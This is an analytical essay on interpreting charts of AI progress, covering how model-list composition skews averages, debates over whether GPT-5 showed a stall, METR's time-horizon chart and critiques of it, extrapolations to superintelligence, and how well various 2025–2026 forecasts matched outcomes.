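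The average score of new models can rise more slowly, or even stop rising, because the mix of models has changed. Suppose companies release four flagship models in each of three years, averaging 100 points, then 110, then 125. In the third year they also release twelve small, cheap models averaging 105. The average for each year's models rises from 100 to 110 and then stays there, even though the flagships improved faster than before. The small models lower the third year's average, but they are progress too, since they score higher than the first year's flagships and cost less to run.

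About half of the 2023 models in Epoch AI's list have 13 billion parameters or fewer, which is small even for that year. None of the 2025 models with a stated size is that small, so the median rose partly because small models had disappeared from the list.

The slowdown in 2026 seems to have a different cause, since small and cheap versions did not become more common. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made up 62% of the 2025 list but 43% of the 2026 list. A larger share of entries now comes from companies behind the frontier. An analyst could reduce the effect of this change by following the same companies throughout, or by fitting a separate trend for each model size.

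These changes also affect the 90th percentile. Adding a hundred small models to the list would bring weaker models into the top tenth and lower the line. Quantile regression solves the problem of lucky records, but it still needs a consistent list of models.

### Open-weight and unreleased models

Open-weight models have a separate frontier because anyone can download them but their makers usually trail the leading developers. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the open-weight record rose by 14.8 points a year from February 2023 to July 2025. This is close to the industry frontier's recent pace, but the rise included a jump that a single trend line doesn't show.

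Up to September 2024, the open-weight record rose by about 12 points a year. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1, the first open-weight reasoning model to set a record in these data, scored almost 7 points above that trend. The three records from DeepSeek-R1 to July 2025 rose by about 11 points a year. Three records are too few to establish a slope, but they suggest that reasoning training gave open-weight models a one-time gain without much changing their rate of improvement.

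The other extreme is models that only a company's own staff can use. Lifland noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (December 2026) that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 179.4. At the pace of about 29 points a year in METR's assessment, that 6.9-point gap is nearly three months of progress.

A reader replied that the internal model was on trend, because an Opus model that kept up the pace of improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached about 185 by mid-November. That comparison is valid only among Anthropic's models. The public index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, includes no other company's unreleased models, so the strongest existing model may belong to a company that the chart shows in second place.

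## Progress charts in public forecasts and argument

Commentators use charts of AI progress to argue that it has stalled or is about to accelerate sharply. They often disagree because they compare a new model with different older ones, or fit different trend lines to the same data.

### GPT-5 and the choice of comparison model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2025) called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*. According to The Decoder, he also considered it barely better than a model from the month before. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and noted that more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back. In Futurism's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already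 Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins reported that progress was "slowing down to a crawl".

Wildeford gave a more detailed assessment in *GPT-5*, going through the benchmarks one by one. GPT-5 was level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It improved on FrontierMath, but only in line with the trend. Grok 4 was then about a month old, and almost any new model's gains look modest when compared with a model released so recently.

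People who rejected the stall claim used longer intervals. A chart from Epoch AI covered the previous twelve months. On GPQA Diamond, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 49% and Grok 4 scored 87% eleven months later. Epoch AI also compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found dramatic improvements both times. It used whichever benchmarks were prominent when each model came out, an approach it called naive. Because the benchmarks differ, this comparison can't show which gain was bigger.

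Ho and colleagues' index puts all these models on one scale. The scores in the table come from the version of their fit that includes pre-2023 models, so they differ slightly from those in the main analysis.

| Older OpenAI model | Months before GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead | Units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 29 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 9 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| o1, December 2024 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
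| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 5 | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| o3, April 2025 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

GPT-5 scored 0.13 units higher than OpenAI's previous best model and 0.53 units higher than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. A sceptic can truthfully cite the first figure, and someone who thinks progress is speeding up can truthfully cite the second. But part of the 0.53-unit gain is progress that OpenAI had made before it released GPT-4.5, because its reasoning model o1 already scored 0.18 units higher than GPT-4.5.

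GPT-5's lead over o3 is small mainly because GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3. As an annual rate, the lead matches the average since GPT-4 but is lower than the 0.69 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured after the 2024 break. At that rate, the lead would have been about 0.21 units. GPT-5 was about six weeks behind that faster trend, which is well short of a stall.

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also larger than the 0.61 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues warn that scores for the early models are especially unreliable. The comparison also depends on which version of GPT-3 is used. Ho and colleagues used text-davinci-001, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 from 2020 was probably weaker, and if it was 0.38 units weaker, the two steps were equal.

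Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributed the belief that progress had stalled to people's expectations. GPT-4 had been a big improvement on GPT-3.5, which was of little practical use, and people expected a similar improvement from the next numbered model. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 felt like a smaller improvement because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the Epoch index has changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost the lead, and the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. At 15 index points a year, scores rise about 2 points in seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 was 7 points above GPT-3.5 when it came out.

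Marcus was right that GPT-5 was an incremental advance on the models of that summer, but the broader claim that AI had stopped getting much better proved wrong. The Epoch frontier kept rising at its faster pace, and METR's time horizons rose from just over 2 hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview nine months later.

### The time-horizon chart in AI 2027

Forecasters use METR's chart more than any other. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

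In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had originally shared, which they had drawn wrongly. A reader who compared the new data with that graph would therefore have thought AI progress was a third slower than forecast, when it was on schedule according to the model.

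Averaging over categories of prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. By July 2026, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. Stretching the scenario to match the slower pace would move its 2027 takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65%, or between about August 2027 and the end of 2028 at 75%. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further.

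The scenario also described the most likely course of events, which can be much earlier than the median forecast. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The most likely single year is 2027, but there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes after it. A reader who knows the scenario only by its title could easily miss this distinction.

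Cotra's forecasts from early 2026 show how much one new data point can change an extrapolation. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

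Cotra acknowledged that the evidence was weak. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had guessed many of the longest task times instead of measuring them. Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful, because projects that take months can usually be split into smaller tasks. If AI agents could do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work, they might make progress on projects of any length, and the horizon would rise sharply.

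In November, frontier models had a time horizon of about a work week on METR's new suite. This is near the top of Cotra's January range and less than half the revised guess. The new suite has different tasks and the year is not over, but so far the January forecast looks too low and the revised one too high.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra's November 2026 post starts from METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In the post's central passage, Cotra writes that if AI is nearly doubling the pace and its effect grows smoothly, "this naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Crunch time is now more than ever*).

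About a year of progress at the old pace took AI from modestly speeding up research to doubling the pace of research. At the doubled pace, the same amount of progress takes six months and doubles the pace again. The next doubling takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and so on. Starting with the six months, these intervals add up to 12 months, by which time progress would be infinitely fast. Cotra says a limit on software efficiency would stop this in reality, but expects the limit to be very far away.

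The result is very sensitive to the measured acceleration. If a year's worth of progress multiplied the pace by k, then doubling the pace takes ln 2 / ln k years' worth of progress, or ln 2 / (k ln k) years at the new pace. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take twice as long as the first. METR said that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

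| Pace now, relative to a year ago | Next doubling | Infinite pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 24 months | 4.1 years |
| 1.4 times | 18 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.7 times | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 times | 2.5 months | 5 months |

Even the value of 2 is uncertain support for the forecast, because the data contain only one doubling. METR fitted two straight lines, so in its fit the pace changed once and has been constant since October 2025. The chart doesn't show that a second doubling would need only as much progress as the first. If each doubling needed 50% more progress than the one before, the sum would be three years instead of one. If each needed twice as much, the pace would double once a year and never become infinite. The forecast depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and a chart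 of past scores can't show that yet.

Lifland and colleagues, who also took METR's estimate seriously, used several methods to forecast when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers. Extrapolating research judgement gave July or September 2027, extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4% in their most aggressive forecast. They could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong, so its new dates deserve some caution.

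In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline, and asked why they were so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's chart. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20%.

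### The case against the time-horizon chart

Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. The essay's best arguments concern the people whose working times set the task lengths. METR had 286 successful attempts at the 97 tasks that supply most of the chart's range, or about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders it had hired. If an expert needs one hour for a "five-hour" task, the chart overstates how much expert work a model can replace.

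Witkin also cites METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than real work. A program scores every task, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and few penalize a single mistake. On the messiest half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin could trace 35 of the 46 task families in the main set and found that 11 had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

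METR did not comment before the essay came out, but it had answered part of the criticism in its original paper. It wrote that even if the horizons were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead to AI doing days or weeks of software work within a decade. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which delays any forecast by just under two years if horizons double every seven months, and by just over one year if they double every four.

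This answer assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks. Witkin replies that it probably isn't, because an expert can save far more time on a long task than on a short one. This is his strongest objection, and correcting for the difference would flatten the trend. Going from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to 16 hours takes 7.9 doublings. If the short tasks were timed correctly but the long ones really took a fifth of the measured time, 5.6 doublings would remain and the doubling time would be about 40% longer. With the largest gap that METR found, a factor of 18, the doubling time would slightly more than double.

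Even under the assumptions most favorable to Witkin's argument, growth is still exponential, at perhaps half the measured rate. The true effect is probably smaller, since METR's engineers already knew the code and most professionals given a new task would not. Models also start without that knowledge, so newcomers are a reasonable comparison for some purposes. Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals treated task lengths as exact, but correcting this barely changed the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

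A reader of the essay replied that METR's follow-up study of other fields had probably refuted the idea that exponential growth was confined to software. That supports using the chart's slope in forecasts. But because of the objection about realism, a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days.

### Misleading charts, scarce data and lost caveats

A chart is deliberately misleading only if the person presenting it knows that a fairer comparison would look different and doesn't say so. None of the charts above clearly meets that test. Comparing GPT-5 with the previous month's models is the right way to decide which model to buy, though a poor way to decide whether progress has stopped. The curve for *AI 2027* was drawn wrongly by accident, and its authors disclosed the error. Ho and colleagues openly called the September 2024 start date of their test forecast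 "maximally pessimistic".

Forecasters have little to replace METR's chart with. It covers the years since 2019 in units that most people understand, while the Epoch data are sparse before 2023. Witkin recommends abandoning the chart and looking for better information. One of his readers objected that the chart clearly contains some signal, so people should update on it at least somewhat. The reader has the better argument, because a slope that might be off by a factor of two is still more informative than no long series. Forecasts that use the chart should account for that uncertainty.

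Most of the damage came when people on both sides repeated a result without its caveats. According to a Futurism passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, the Edinburgh researcher Michael Rovatsos wrote only that it was "possible" that GPT-5's release marked a shift. Futurism's headline about "peak AI" was far less cautious.

METR's hedged estimates for Anthropic, including its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, were also repeated with less hedging. Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR "discovered a 2x acceleration of AI capabilities" and believed that almost all of it came from AI. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, as saying that METR's research "finds" that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 70% faster. That number combines METR's uncertain ratio with its guess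 about AI's share. Shlegeris still hedged his conclusion, giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

Careful readers also lose details. Cotra described the doubling as relative to the previous twelve months, whereas METR's baseline covers about nineteen months. But Cotra kept the most important condition, in a subtitle that begins "If acceleration compounds". Häggström kept it too, and explained that "naively" refers to the simplified modelling. Mowshowitz's summary still describes the extrapolation as naive but omits the assumption that acceleration is smooth.

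### Whose reading of the trend did better

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

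| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
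| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread low scores. On the S-curve behind the Epoch index, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much added capability as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who treated the rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain would therefore badly underestimate later scores.

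On these questions, people who extended the faster trend did better than those who expected the old one to return, and much better than those who thought progress had stalled. Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

However, the test partly counts one surprise several times, because several of the biggest misses concern mathematics and programming. Todd also graded his own forecasts. Only five of them were formal, and three of those fell within his stated ranges. Outside the benchmarks, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

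Other selections of forecasts give different results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August, it had settled five of them and counted one as a hit, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions with a fixed deadline can easily fail, and one that comes true six months late gets the same grade as one that never comes true.

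A survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI helped analyse in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, had mixed results. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures, though Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

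Todd's results support the claim that the faster pace after 2024 would continue. They are much weaker evidence about Cotra's extrapolation, which depends on the pace itself continuing to double. A forecaster who drew one straight line through the Epoch scores from September 2024 onwards would have done well on most of Todd's questions without expecting any further acceleration.
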